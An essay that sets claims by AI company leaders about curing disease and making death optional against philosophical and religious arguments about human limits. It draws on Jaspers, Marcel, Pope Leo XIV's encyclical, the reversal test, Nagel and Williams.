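# Should advanced AI solve death, suffering and conflict?

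## What is being proposed, and what do the words mean?

Leaders of several AI companies have said that advanced AI could cure most diseases within about a decade and might eventually let people decide how long to live. Some also hope it will relieve mental illness and help bring peace. These hopes have revived an old dispute in philosophy and religion. Many people regard death, suffering and conflict as simply evils, which humanity has put up with only because it had no remedy. Critics answer that some of the goods in a human life depend on them. Much depends on exactly what someone proposes to remove, and the words in the debate are loose enough that two people can argue at length while meaning different things.

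### What AI leaders have promised

On 4 November 2026, Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke at a Wall Street Journal technology event about "death becoming a choice" and added, "All of this is possible." TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) quotes both remarks. Brockman gave no date for this and, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá ‘tornar a morte uma escolha’, prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026), said it was still some way off. He also made a more modest forecast of significant strides in biology, health and the curing of diseases within 12 to 18 months, which can be checked by May 2028.

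Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave a much fuller version of the promise in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asked what it could do in its first five to ten years. The essay covers physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei guessed that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time, a "compressed 21st century". McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, sums up the medical part as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also wrote that people who are children now "with luck may also be able to live as long as they want".

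The estimate rests on Amodei's view that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring living systems or intervening in them, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If talent is the scarce ingredient, a vast supply of artificial researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Amodei does not predict a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. The argument's main weakness is the premise about talent. Researchers who succeed repeatedly may be unusually able, but they may also have the best laboratories, which are much harder to multiply than artificial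 researchers.

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) dealt with the risks of the same powerful systems. His medical forecast, meanwhile, has become bolder. On 23 September 2026 he said a cure for most diseases was possible within five to ten years, provided that AI was used at every stage of biomedical research, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026). In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". That sentence, quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), does not include the September condition. The 2024 forecast also counted its years from the arrival of powerful AI, and Amodei then had different goals for each of the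 four diseases, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out. In 2024 he gave not wanting to sound like a propagandist as one reason for saying little about AI's benefits. That worry applies most to a pitch to investors, which is another reason for some caution about the November claim.

By late 2026, AI had sped up medical research but had not produced a cure. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. Claude had also helped scientists shrink components of a cancer therapy by 70%, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, had raised $5 billion in November but had yet to begin a human trial, according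 to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

MIT Technology Review also said that human testing usually takes seven years, and for that reason called cures for humanity's ills within a decade impossible. At that pace, a drug would have to enter trials by late 2029 to finish them by late 2036. Amodei had already answered this objection. He argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well and won approval in nine months. His reply is fair for a drug that clears a tumour in weeks. It is weakest for death from old age, because ageing takes decades, and Amodei concedes that researchers would need a quicker way to test drugs against it.

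### How death became an engineering problem

The hope of defeating death by science is much older than AI. In *Technology defeating death*, the philosopher Simona Chiodo (2026) traces how Western writers came to treat death as a technical fault rather than a metaphysical matter to understand and accept. Ancient philosophers mostly advised acceptance. The Epicureans held that pleasures are finite and that immortality could not increase them, and the Stoics held that death makes later generations possible. In the Middle Ages, the friar Roger Bacon reasoned from the Bible that people could still live for a thousand years after the Fall. He concluded that the later shortening of life was an accident of history, which people might remedy "wholly or in part". In the Renaissance, Luigi Cornaro recommended eating little and assured readers that God wishes everyone to reach extreme old age.

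By 1795 the French thinker Condorcet had made the prediction without the theology. He expected progress to one day leave only "extraordinary accidents" and the slow decay of the vital forces as causes of death. The average length of life would then have "no assignable value", meaning that nobody could name its upper limit. In the twentieth century, fewer people expected a life after this one, which made death look like a pure loss. Medicine also brought infections under control, so far more people lived long enough to die of old age.

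Chiodo borrows the decisive step from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who observed in 1992 that doctors fight particular tumours and infections rather than mortality itself. Each of these has a cause, and each cause looks preventable in principle. People who think of death as the sum of such cases can see it as a list of problems to repair. Aubrey de Grey, a well-known advocate of life extension, similarly writes that the ageing of a body, like that of a car, is "merely a maintenance problem". Altos Labs, a company that Jeff Bezos helped to fund, works on reprogramming cells to a more youthful state. Calico, which Google founded in 2013, aims to delay the start of ageing or slow it down. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson spends about $2 million a year on a strict daily routine with the motto "Don't die".

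It is doubtful that death is preventable just because many of its causes are. A patient who survives a heart attack at 80 soon develops another illness, and being able to prevent each cause on its own doesn't mean we could prevent all of them together. Chiodo grants that some in the field want only longer, healthier lives, but the claim that the science of ageing is increasingly a means to immortality is also open to question. Johnson fits that claim, but Calico's stated aim does not, and company slogans are weak evidence of what a whole field of researchers wants.

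In a passage from his 2024 essay, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, Amodei notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, and infers that a second doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". But much of the first doubling came from saving infants, young mothers and people with infections, which let more people reach old age but did little to slow ageing. The longest life on record, Jeanne Calment's, lasted 122 years. Raising the average to 150 would require medicine to slow or reverse ageing, so the old trend is a poor guide to whether it can be done.

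Some critics fear that a project of this kind has no natural stopping place. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay published in The New Atlantis at the start of this century, describes a slope from Francis Bacon's "relief of man's estate" through the redesign of human beings to their replacement by machines. It argues against writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to minds leaving their bodies permanently. Brockman's and Amodei's promises about disease and lifespan are far from that, and Amodei said he wanted to avoid the tone of talk about uploaded minds. Whether the worry applies to their promises depends on what they mean by death and by solving it.

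### What the three words cover

Condorcet still allowed for accidental deaths, which present-day slogans tend to leave out. An *indefinite lifespan* is a life without ageing that can still end by accident, violence or choice. *True immortality* is a life that cannot end. If medicine eliminated ageing and disease, and everyone then had a constant one in 2,000 risk of dying each year, the average life would last about 2,000 years. Half of any group would be dead after roughly 1,400 years, and eventually everyone would die. Death would literally be a choice only for someone whom nothing could kill against their will, so Brockman presumably meant that people might no longer have to die of age or illness.

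"Suffering" covers bodily pain, unhappiness and grief, which are quite different. The pain of a drilled tooth is a sensation, and an anaesthetic removes it without taking away anything the patient cares about. Unhappiness can last for years, whether or not the person can name a cause. Amodei's essay includes depression and schizophrenia among the conditions that AI might help to cure. It also includes the everyday problems of billions of people, which Amodei thinks can often be seen as much milder versions of such disorders. That is a large step, because it treats ordinary low spirits as a medical problem. Unlike pain and unhappiness, grief is about somebody. A drug that stopped a widow from grieving would spare her pain, but it would also change how she responds to her husband's death, and she might not want to become someone who does not mind that he died.

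Conflict can mean violence, a clash of interests or a clash of values. Two villages that share a river may fight over its water. The police can stop the violence, but both villages will still want the same water. A desalination plant might resolve that clash of interests by supplying enough for both. If one village holds the river sacred and the other wants to dam it, however, no amount of extra water will help, because they disagree about what the river is for. Technology that produces abundance therefore helps most with conflicts over supply. To end a clash of values, an AI would have to change what somebody believes or overrule them.

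### What "solve" can mean

Solving a problem can mean *reducing* it, *making it optional* or *abolishing* it. Calico aims to reduce ageing, so that it comes later or more slowly, but people would still grow old. Amodei describes children who live as long as they want, which would make ageing optional, since they could presumably decline the treatment. Johnson's website has the phrase "defeating all causes of human and planetary death", which means abolition, and abolition removes a thing even for people who would have kept it. Making a problem optional works better for some problems than for others. A patient can decide alone whether to take a drug, but peace needs the other side's agreement.

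It also matters whether the instructions treat a problem as a target, a constraint or an option. Suppose a school canteen is worried about sugar. If low sugar is the *target*, a quantity to push down as far as possible, the cook drops the puddings, then the fruit, and then has a reason to search the pupils' bags, because less sugar is always better and the instruction sets no stopping point. If it is a *constraint*, a limit to respect while pursuing other goals, the cook tries to make good lunches and keeps each one below 20 grams of sugar. If it is an *option*, a means that people may take or refuse, the cook offers a sugar-free pudding next to the ordinary one and lets the pupils choose. Similarly, an AI could have the fewest possible deaths as its target, work on something else under a rule never to kill anyone, or design therapies for whoever wants them. A press release might describe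 any of these systems as AI against death, but they would behave quite differently.

### Four answers that recur

Some people would remove death, suffering and conflict altogether, and suspect that these seem valuable only because people have long been used to them. Others would keep certain limits because they think love, courage or politics depends on them. The philosopher Karl Jaspers held that a person can face death, suffering and struggle but cannot remove them, and a papal encyclical makes a religious case for accepting limits. A more liberal answer is to provide the means and let each person choose, which is how Brockman and Amodei phrase their hopes about death. There is also a case for postponing the decision until people better understand the technology and its effects. People would go on dying in the meantime, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to weigh those deaths against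 the risks of haste.

People often answer differently for each problem, and even for different versions of the same one. Chiodo would turn down immortality, partly because it would rule out the experience of ageing towards death, but shows some interest in 150 healthy years, as long as living that long didn't shorten other people's lives or mean handing daily decisions over to self-tracking devices. Similarly, someone might want to end ageing and chronic pain but keep the ability to grieve, and dread a country without political disagreement.

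## When is a problem part of human life and not a defect?

Whether people should try to remove death, suffering or conflict depends partly on what else would be lost. A *solvable defect* is a bad feature of human life that people could remove without losing anything of comparable value. A *constitutive problem* is a bad or hard feature that some important good, or being human at all, depends on. Critics who regard death or suffering as constitutive often call it "part of human life", which can mean at least five things: that nobody could remove it, that the person asking about it is caught up in it, that some good would be logically impossible without it, that it causes some good, or that a creature without it would not be human. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

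### Limits that nobody can remove

Karl Jaspers (1883–1969), a German psychiatrist who became a philosopher, used the term *boundary situation* for a problem that people can face but not remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Jaspers* recounts that he introduced the idea in 1919. He developed it in *Philosophy* (1932), which describes four such situations: death, suffering, struggle and guilt.

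Basile explains in *Systematics and unity of Jaspers' boundary situations* that, for Jaspers, technology can change any particular situation, but nobody can avoid being in some situation. A sick man who recovers has new worries. Similarly, medicine and politics aim to reduce suffering, but a world without any is unattainable. Struggle is inescapable because even a strict pacifist, by refusing to fight, abandons people who needed protection. Guilt is inescapable because no one can act without harming somebody. Jaspers, who had a chronic lung disease from childhood and lived to 86, credited strict care of his health with letting him work.

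Removing a problem, or showing how to, would refute the claim that it is permanent. Jaspers's version is hard to refute because it concerns death and suffering in general. If medicine ended ageing, people could still die in accidents, and if it cured depression, they could still be disappointed. His claim is also compatible with curing every known disease, so it gives little guidance to a doctor or an AI company.

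In *Existential boundaries*, Gutschmidt (2025) suggests that people cannot imagine a life without these limits. They understand the words "living forever" but get lost when they try to picture infinite time. Gutschmidt therefore doubts whether it makes sense to speak of a boundary when nobody can imagine what lies beyond it, and thinks that letting go of the wish to cross it can be a relief. That may be right about infinite life, but anyone can picture a healthy woman of 140, which is much closer to what Amodei has in mind.

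The fact that something is permanent is also no reason to value it. Jaspers gave a different reason to value suffering, that a person's deeper possibilities would "remain dormant" in a life of nothing but happiness. That could be false even if suffering were permanent.

### Questions that change with the person asking

The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel (1889–1973) distinguished a *problem* from a *mystery*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gabriel (-Honoré) Marcel* quotes his description of a problem as something "which I find completely before me". A flat tyre is a problem in this sense, because anyone with a jack and a spare wheel can change it, no matter whose car it is. A mystery is a question that includes the person asking it, so a different person would be asking a different question. Marcel's examples include love, freedom and evil. A philosopher can discuss in general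 terms why a good God would allow evil, but a father whose child has died has to find out for himself how he can go on.

If a technique works for anybody and leaves no question unanswered, what it solves is a problem and not a mystery in Marcel's sense. Toothache is a problem, even though the patient is closely involved, because the dentist gives everyone the same injection. Cancer is a mixed case. Removing the tumour is a problem for the surgeon, but only the patient can decide what to do with the year she may have left. If the operation succeeds, she no longer has to make that decision, and she is unlikely to regret that. Marcel accepted that technology has its proper place but objected to treating it as the answer to everything. His distinction helps to identify questions that no technique can answer, but it is not a reason to preserve the illnesses and losses that make people ask them.

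### Goods that need something bad

Some goods seem to logically require an evil. Nobody can be brave about something they know is safe, or forgive a wrong they know never happened. To refute such a claim, someone has to give a coherent description of the good without the evil, which is often partly possible. A firefighter who enters a building that was never going to collapse is still brave if he thought it might, so courage requires only a belief that there is danger. Even where a good does require an evil, that isn't enough reason to cause the evil, and no town sets fires so that its firefighters can be brave.

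Other goods may depend on an evil causally. We can test the claim that illness teaches patience by looking for patient people who have never been ill, and for ill people who have only become bitter. A causal claim can also be true for centuries and then stop being true when somebody finds another way to get the same good. People used to become immune to smallpox by surviving it, until vaccination gave them immunity without the disease.

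The claim that we would not be human without some problem is partly about how to use the word "human". It is false if even one human lacks the problem. Even if every human has it, that doesn't show we should keep it, because a creature that no longer counted as human might still have a better life. Few people regret that our distant ancestors, who were not human, evolved into humans.

Smallpox fails all five tests for a problem that is part of human life. The severe form killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and for most of history people had no protection from it. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Nurses showed devotion to smallpox patients, and the patients showed courage, but people still have plenty of other occasions for both. Eradication made nobody less human, and people no longer need to ask how to face the disease.

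Pain in childbirth once seemed more like a part of human life than it does now. In Genesis it is part of God's sentence on Eve, and when the Scottish doctor James Young Simpson began giving women ether and chloroform in labour in 1847, some people objected on religious grounds. Effective pain relief showed that the pain was not a permanent part of childbirth. A mother's love does not depend on the pain either, since women who have an epidural love their children, as do fathers and adoptive parents. Some women prefer to give birth without drugs and are proud of having done it. That achievement does require the pain, but these women can still have it by declining the epidural.

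The eradication of smallpox doesn't show that every remaining human limit is a defect to remove. People choose examples like smallpox from the limits medicine has already removed, and they choose them because the removal went well. The helplessness of babies is also a limit, and it exhausts parents. But hardly anyone would want a drug that let newborns look after themselves, because most of what parents and small children do together would disappear.

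### The Pope's case for limits

Pope Leo XIV makes the best-known recent defence of human limits in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) released on 25 May 2026. Leo fears that AI will make it normal to equate a full life with having more, reducing weakness and eliminating uncertainty. People who think this way come to see themselves as "a project to be optimized". He believes that intelligence can crowd out affection and relationships, much as one species can spread through an ecosystem until it ruins the balance. He would judge a civilisation by the care it gives, and he says that people learn to care by doing things like reading to a child or keeping an old person company.

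Leo connects the outlook he fears with *transhumanism*, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and with *posthumanism*, which questions whether humans have a special place. He worries that seeing human beings as something to perfect or surpass makes it easier to think some lives less worthy than others and to demand "necessary sacrifices" from the most vulnerable, though he does not object to technology itself.

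Leo argues that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them", though people now tend to see incapacity, illness, old age, suffering and vulnerability as "a defect to be corrected". He writes that compassion, generosity and worship have their place within our limits, and that people who fall ill or lose someone can discover a new wisdom and the closeness of others. He therefore thinks people should integrate inner suffering into their lives and not suppress it. In his view, eliminating suffering entirely would also extinguish love and desire, because those who love cannot avoid suffering. A life that renounced all this to escape every limit "would no longer be human". He adds that accepting our finitude helps us to recognise the dignity of other people and to be scandalised by injustice.

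Leo also says it is right to try to relieve suffering, and he welcomes technology that does so as long as people keep their capacity for relationship and love. He therefore opposes abolishing suffering but not reducing it. A cure for Alzheimer's would easily meet his condition, because the disease damages relationships.

This argument includes several of the five claims, some stronger than others. The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said at the encyclical's launch that limits are part of how we learn compassion and generosity. Limits plausibly do have this effect, but that does not show that people could learn compassion in no other way. Leo's own example, reading to a child, involves the child's dependence but no suffering. The claim about love is harder to answer, at least for grief, which many people regard as an unavoidable part of loving someone.

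The claim that death and suffering are necessary for being human fits badly with Leo's own religion. In his December *General Audience*, Leo XIV (2025) spoke of "the joy of life without end" that Christians expect after death. If the people who enjoy it are still human, neither dying nor suffering can be necessary for being human. Leo could reply that both belong to human life on earth, and that only God's grace can take people beyond them. But then the dispute is about who may remove these limits, and an unbeliever has little reason to accept his answer.

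Some readers think the argument does not need religion. The National Catholic Register's *Magnifica Humanitas* points out that Leo starts from human limits, which every culture knows, and not from the belief that God made man in his image. Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, also defends the special dignity of human beings without theology. He finds it in how people respond to one another. They give each other names rather than numbers, treat the dead with solemnity, and know in the background that everyone has been born and will die. This is a good reason not to think of people as machines, but a weaker reason to keep the present lifespan, because people who no longer aged would still know that they could die.

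The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, had covered similar ground two months earlier in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, published in March 2026. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* rejects both denying human fragility and resigning ourselves to it. It welcomes medical progress in prevention and early diagnosis, and it distinguishes fighting unjust conditions from resenting human nature itself. It treats dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life. It says that God does not directly will a congenital disability, but that the disability can become an inseparable part of who a person is and an opportunity for wisdom and beauty.

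The commission adds the idea of *polar tensions*, pairs of opposites that people have to live with and cannot resolve by abolishing one side. The individual and the community are one such pair. Somebody who always got his own way would not really belong to a community, and a community that ignored what its members wanted would be a kind of prison, so this pair supports the commission's point well. Another pair is the finite and the infinite, but much less follows from it, because a person who lived to 300 would still be finite. The commission asks for a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible", but people who disagree about life extension disagree about where that balance lies.

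### Transhumanist replies

Orban, in *Where the Pope is right about AI*, campaigns for human enhancement but agrees with Leo that people's worth does not depend on what they produce, and wants a right to live with dignity without being enhanced. However, he considers human limits "contingent rather than sacred", and gives the example of parents who would keep modern medicine from their children. Leo would presumably want the children treated, since he approves of relieving suffering. The example is still awkward for Leo because his list of limits includes illness, old age and vulnerability, and he gives no rule for deciding which to accept and which to cure.

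Christians disagree about whether death is a necessary part of human life. In his December address, Pope Leo called death "a constitutive part" of life because it is the passage to eternal life. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, replied in January, before the encyclical appeared. In *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death* (2026), he argues that the resurrection reveals death as an evil to overcome. He notes that Jesus told his disciples to raise the dead and that Paul wrote "we will not all sleep", which he takes to mean that some people will become immortal without dying first. He therefore counts technology among the works through which believers act on their faith. He grants that science cannot guarantee happiness and that some suffering is worse than death. Both men look forward to eternal life, but if Cannon reads Paul correctly, some people will reach it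 without dying.

*On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a newsletter essay from christiantranshumanism, is a milder reply that accepts much of the encyclical. It suggests that Christian humanism, as a philosophy of the Renaissance, may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age, but does not name a question that Christian humanism fails to answer. The *Open Request for Dialogue with Pope Leo XIV on Posthumanism* makes a more specific complaint. It says that Leo confuses posthumanists with transhumanists, and that posthumanists have always denied that anyone is "more human" than anyone else. If so, his warning about ranking lives does not apply to their beliefs, but people could still come to rank lives without intending to. For example, once most people could avoid old age through treatment, voters might become less willing to pay for the care of those who had refused it.

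### Is compassion worth the suffering?

Leo stops short of saying that we should preserve suffering so that people can be compassionate. Others have come close to saying it, particularly when explaining why God permits evil. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), the philosopher Thomas Hurka gives a reason to reject the idea. He agrees that compassion is good in itself, and not only because it leads people to help. But he holds that an attitude is always less good or bad than the thing it is directed at, so compassion for a pain is less good than the pain is bad.

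Hurka limits the value of compassion so that it can never outweigh the pain it responds to. Suppose that a man's pain has a value of −10 and his sister's compassion for it has a value of +3, for a total of −7. If a drug removes the pain, the compassion goes too and the total rises to 0. Without the limit, her compassion could be worth +12, and the total with the pain would be +2. The sister would then have a reason to hide the drug so that she could go on feeling sorry for him, which is absurd because a compassionate person wants the pain to stop.

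The limit applies to each attitude separately, so several people's compassion can still add up to more than the pain. If four relatives each feel compassion worth +3, the sum is +12 and the pain again seems worth having. Avoiding this result requires an extra assumption, that all the compassion for a pain, taken together, cannot outweigh it. The assumption seems right, because nobody thinks an accident could become a good thing if enough sympathetic people watched it on television.

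Hurka's argument also leaves out goods that are not attitudes towards the evil. If two patients meet on a cancer ward and become friends for life, their friendship is not a feeling about cancer, so the argument allows that it could be worth more than the illness was bad. The useful question is whether they could have become friends somewhere else. The argument does not refute Leo's claim that a life without any suffering would be a life without love, because that claim is about losing love, not compassion for suffering. Where nobody can remove a pain, compassion remains a good response to it.

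### The reversal tests

People may also defend a limit just because they are used to it. Psychologists call this *status quo bias*, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The paper cites, among other evidence, a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their less reliable service, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

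Bostrom and Ord designed the *reversal test* to detect status quo bias in ethics. Their main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence, but the test also works for lifespan, as in LessWrong's entry *reversal test*, which quotes their reasoning. Suppose a drug would raise the normal healthy lifespan from 80 years to 100, and a critic thinks the results would be bad overall. If we asked whether lowering it to 60 would be good, the critic would almost certainly say no. The critic must then believe that 80 is better than both 60 and 100. But nobody chose 80 because it was best for us, and of all the lifespans humans might have had, only a few could be better than both slightly shorter and slightly longer ones. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were one of them. The critic therefore needs to give a reason, and without one we may suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord accept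 that critics can often do so.

One good reason to prefer the current lifespan is that people have adapted to it by planning careers, pensions and inheritances around it. The International Theological Commission observes that many institutions grew up to meet shared needs, and asks what would become of those institutions. If we have arranged our lives to fit 80 years, we should expect 80 to suit us better than 60 or 100. The electricity customers may have been sensible for the same reason, since a household used to power cuts may already own a generator. But people can adapt again, as they did when life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so adaptation is a better argument for changing slowly than for never changing.

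Critics can also point to the risks and drawbacks of the change. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, Bostrom and Ord added a second test because people estimate risks badly and tend to exaggerate a change's drawbacks. In the *double reversal test*, pollution is about to cut the normal lifespan from 80 years to 60. A drug that adds 20 years would keep it at 80, and nearly everyone would want to use it. Decades later the pollution clears, and anyone who keeps taking the drug will live to 100. Should people stop taking it, so that they die at 80? Anyone who says no apparently thinks that 100 years with the drug are better than 80 without it, which is the choice the critic faced at the beginning. A critic who rejected the drug because of its effect on pensions should want people to give it up now, since the pensions would be in just as much trouble.

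The second test is ingenious, but it may introduce a bias of its own. By the time the pollution clears, people have taken the drug for decades, so it has become part of the status quo. They may be reluctant to give it up for the same reason the electricity customers were reluctant to switch. It also seems worse to take a medicine away from people who rely on it than never to introduce it. Clarke (2016) argues that even the original reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord supposed, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

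Both tests are about amounts, and they work best against someone who defends the present amount. Leo wants less suffering and objects only to having none, so he can consistently say that more would be worse. Similarly, a person could prefer living 100 years to 80, and 1,000 to 100, and still not want a life that could never end, perhaps because, as Bernard Williams argued, it would eventually become tedious.

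## Is death a defect for the person who dies?

Williams's fear of tedium concerns people who live too long. Most people die while there are still things they want to do, which seems obviously bad for them. Philosophers have disputed this for more than 2,000 years, because someone who has died no longer exists and so cannot suffer from being dead. A death matters to other people too, but the dispute has mostly been about the person who dies.

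### What death takes away

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it has not arrived as long as we exist, and once it arrives we no longer exist. The usual reply, the *deprivation account*, is that death is bad because of the good things it prevents. The best-known version is in Nagel's *Death* (1970), which sets aside the question of an afterlife and takes death to be the permanent end of a person.

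On this account, the state of being dead is not bad. Bach had more life than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare has not had more death than Proust, although he died three centuries earlier. We also would not much pity a woman whom doctors froze for 300 years and then woke with her remaining decades still ahead of her. She would miss her friends, but she would not have lost any of her own life.

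An Epicurean can object that a loss is not bad for someone who never feels it. But Nagel thinks that if a man's friends mock him behind his back, this is a misfortune for him even if he never finds out. Discovering a betrayal upsets people because betrayal is already bad, so it would be odd if the upset were all that made it bad.

Nagel also describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him in the mental condition of a contented baby. A full stomach and a dry nappy satisfy him, and he does not mind what has happened. He was in much the same condition at three months old, when nobody pitied him. We pity him now because of the life he would have had without the injury. Death takes away all of the life a person would otherwise have had, so we can pity someone who has died for the same reason.

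But the injured man is still alive, which makes it easier to say that something is bad for him. Nagel replies that a dead man also lived at particular times and places, so we can say who suffered the loss even if we cannot say when. This seems right, because we already think of some other wrongs this way. A son who breaks the promise he made at his father's deathbed wrongs his father, even though his father will never know.

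The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, pointed out that nobody is distressed by the eternity before their own birth, and inferred that the eternity after death should not distress us either. Nagel replied that the poet Keats would have lived longer if he had not died in his twenties, but could not have been born a century earlier, because anyone born then would have been somebody else. Nagel was not fully satisfied with this answer because of an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people hatch from spores that have existed for thousands of years and could have hatched much sooner. Someone who hatched late would have missed years of life and might regret it, but would not feel about it as people feel about death. Nagel concluded that the deprivation account leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness.

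Nagel suspects that death in old age may be a tragedy too, only a more widespread one. He accepts that Keats, who died young, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, and most people consider Keats's death more tragic. His most serious worry was that it may not be a misfortune at all to miss years that no human being could have had, just as a mole is not unfortunate to be nearly blind. But unlike the mole, which has never enjoyed seeing, we know from living what death will take. Nor does it help that everyone dies, since six months of agony before death would be no easier to bear if all of us were certain to go through it.

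If medicine could stop ageing, Nagel's worry about old age would mostly disappear, since the years Tolstoy missed would be years he could have had. The deprivation account would still not show that his death was bad. On this account, a death is as bad as the missed life would have been good, so if a very long life became unbearable, dying before that point would be no loss.

### Bostrom's dragon

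Bostrom (2002), in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, uses a story to argue against death. A dragon demands 10,000 people a day to eat, and later 100,000. Nobody can hurt it, so people get used to it. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and orators explain that the dragon has its place in the natural order. When engineers propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality objects that a finite life is a blessing for everyone, "whether he knows it or not". A small boy says the dragon is bad and he wants his granny back. The kingdom spends twelve years building the missile, the dragon dies, and the king asks why they started so late.

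The dragon represents ageing, and Bostrom concludes that we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of it. He wants to lengthen the healthy part of life and thinks that extra years of sickness would be pointless.

The fable shows well how people can stop noticing a harm they see every day, but it is much less persuasive to someone who doubts that a far longer life would be good. The dragon's victims are old but as vigorous as the young, so the reader assumes that they would have gone on enjoying themselves. The dragon is also separate from its victims, so killing it saves them without changing them, whereas nobody knows how several centuries of life would change a person. Bostrom admits that the survivors would have to find ways to keep life meaningful beyond the age of 70, and he trusts them to adapt, but his critics doubt that they would.

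### How long a life without ageing would last

Some of the critics' arguments are about living forever, which ending ageing would not achieve. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries have about a 0.05 to 0.08% chance of dying in any one year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If people stopped ageing and kept a constant annual risk of 0.07%, they would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

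The share of people still alive after *t* years would be about e^(−0.0007*t*). It falls to one half when *t* is 0.693 divided by 0.0007, so the median person would live another 990 years. The average is higher because a few people would live far longer.

| Years from now | Share still alive |
|---|---|
| 100 | 93% |
| 500 | 70% |
| 990 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

If eight billion people started out like this, the last of them would almost certainly die between 30,000 and 40,000 years from now. These figures depend heavily on the yearly risk of death. The ageing researcher Steven Austad has estimated that people immune to ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average, which implies a yearly risk about a quarter of Bostrom's.

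In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) call this kind of life *medical immortality*, or an indefinite lifespan. Someone with true immortality would survive even a direct hit from a nuclear bomb. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it hard to imagine how that could happen outside religion, and suggest that the debate focus on medical immortality.

If the risk of death stayed constant, people's remaining life expectancy would not fall as they got older. A woman of 20 and a woman of 900 would both have 1,400 years left on average, because neither would be wearing out.

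### Williams's case against living forever

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would be intolerable for any human being. The title comes from a Karel Čapek play about a singer, Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. By Williams's count, she has been 42 for 300 years, and she has become bored, indifferent and cold. She says that in the end singing and silence are the same, and she refuses another dose and dies.

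Williams agreed with Nagel that death is usually bad for the person who dies. His explanation relies on *categorical desires*, which are desires that give a person a reason to go on living. A man who wants painkillers may want them only for as long as he happens to be alive, and might also want to die. That is a conditional desire. If he wants to finish his novel or see his daughter grow up, he has a reason to stay alive. The argument against living forever then runs roughly as follows:

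1. A person has a reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires.
2. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it would really be me, and if that life would suit the aims I have now.
3. Over an endless life, my character would either stay much the same or change.
4. If it stayed the same, then everything that could happen to a person of that character, and mean something to them, would eventually have happened. I would lose my categorical desires, as Elina did.
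5. If it changed enough to keep me interested, I could not tell whether that life would suit the aims I have now.
6. So an endless life is not worth wanting.

Williams thought that anyone with a human character would eventually become as bored as Elina, not just someone unlucky or unusually dull. He also did not accept that a person could escape boredom by becoming completely absorbed in, say, philosophy. He suggested that someone so absorbed would literally have lost herself, so the endless life would no longer be hers.

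The fifth premise looks weaker than the fourth. A boy of 15 may find everything that will interest him at 50 very dull, but that gives him no reason to hope he dies at 40. Williams could answer that the boy and the man have a good deal in common, while a person's character might change completely over 10,000 years. That may be right, but it would be a reason for me to care less about the year 12000, not to want to die before then, since at every point the next decade would contain things I wanted.

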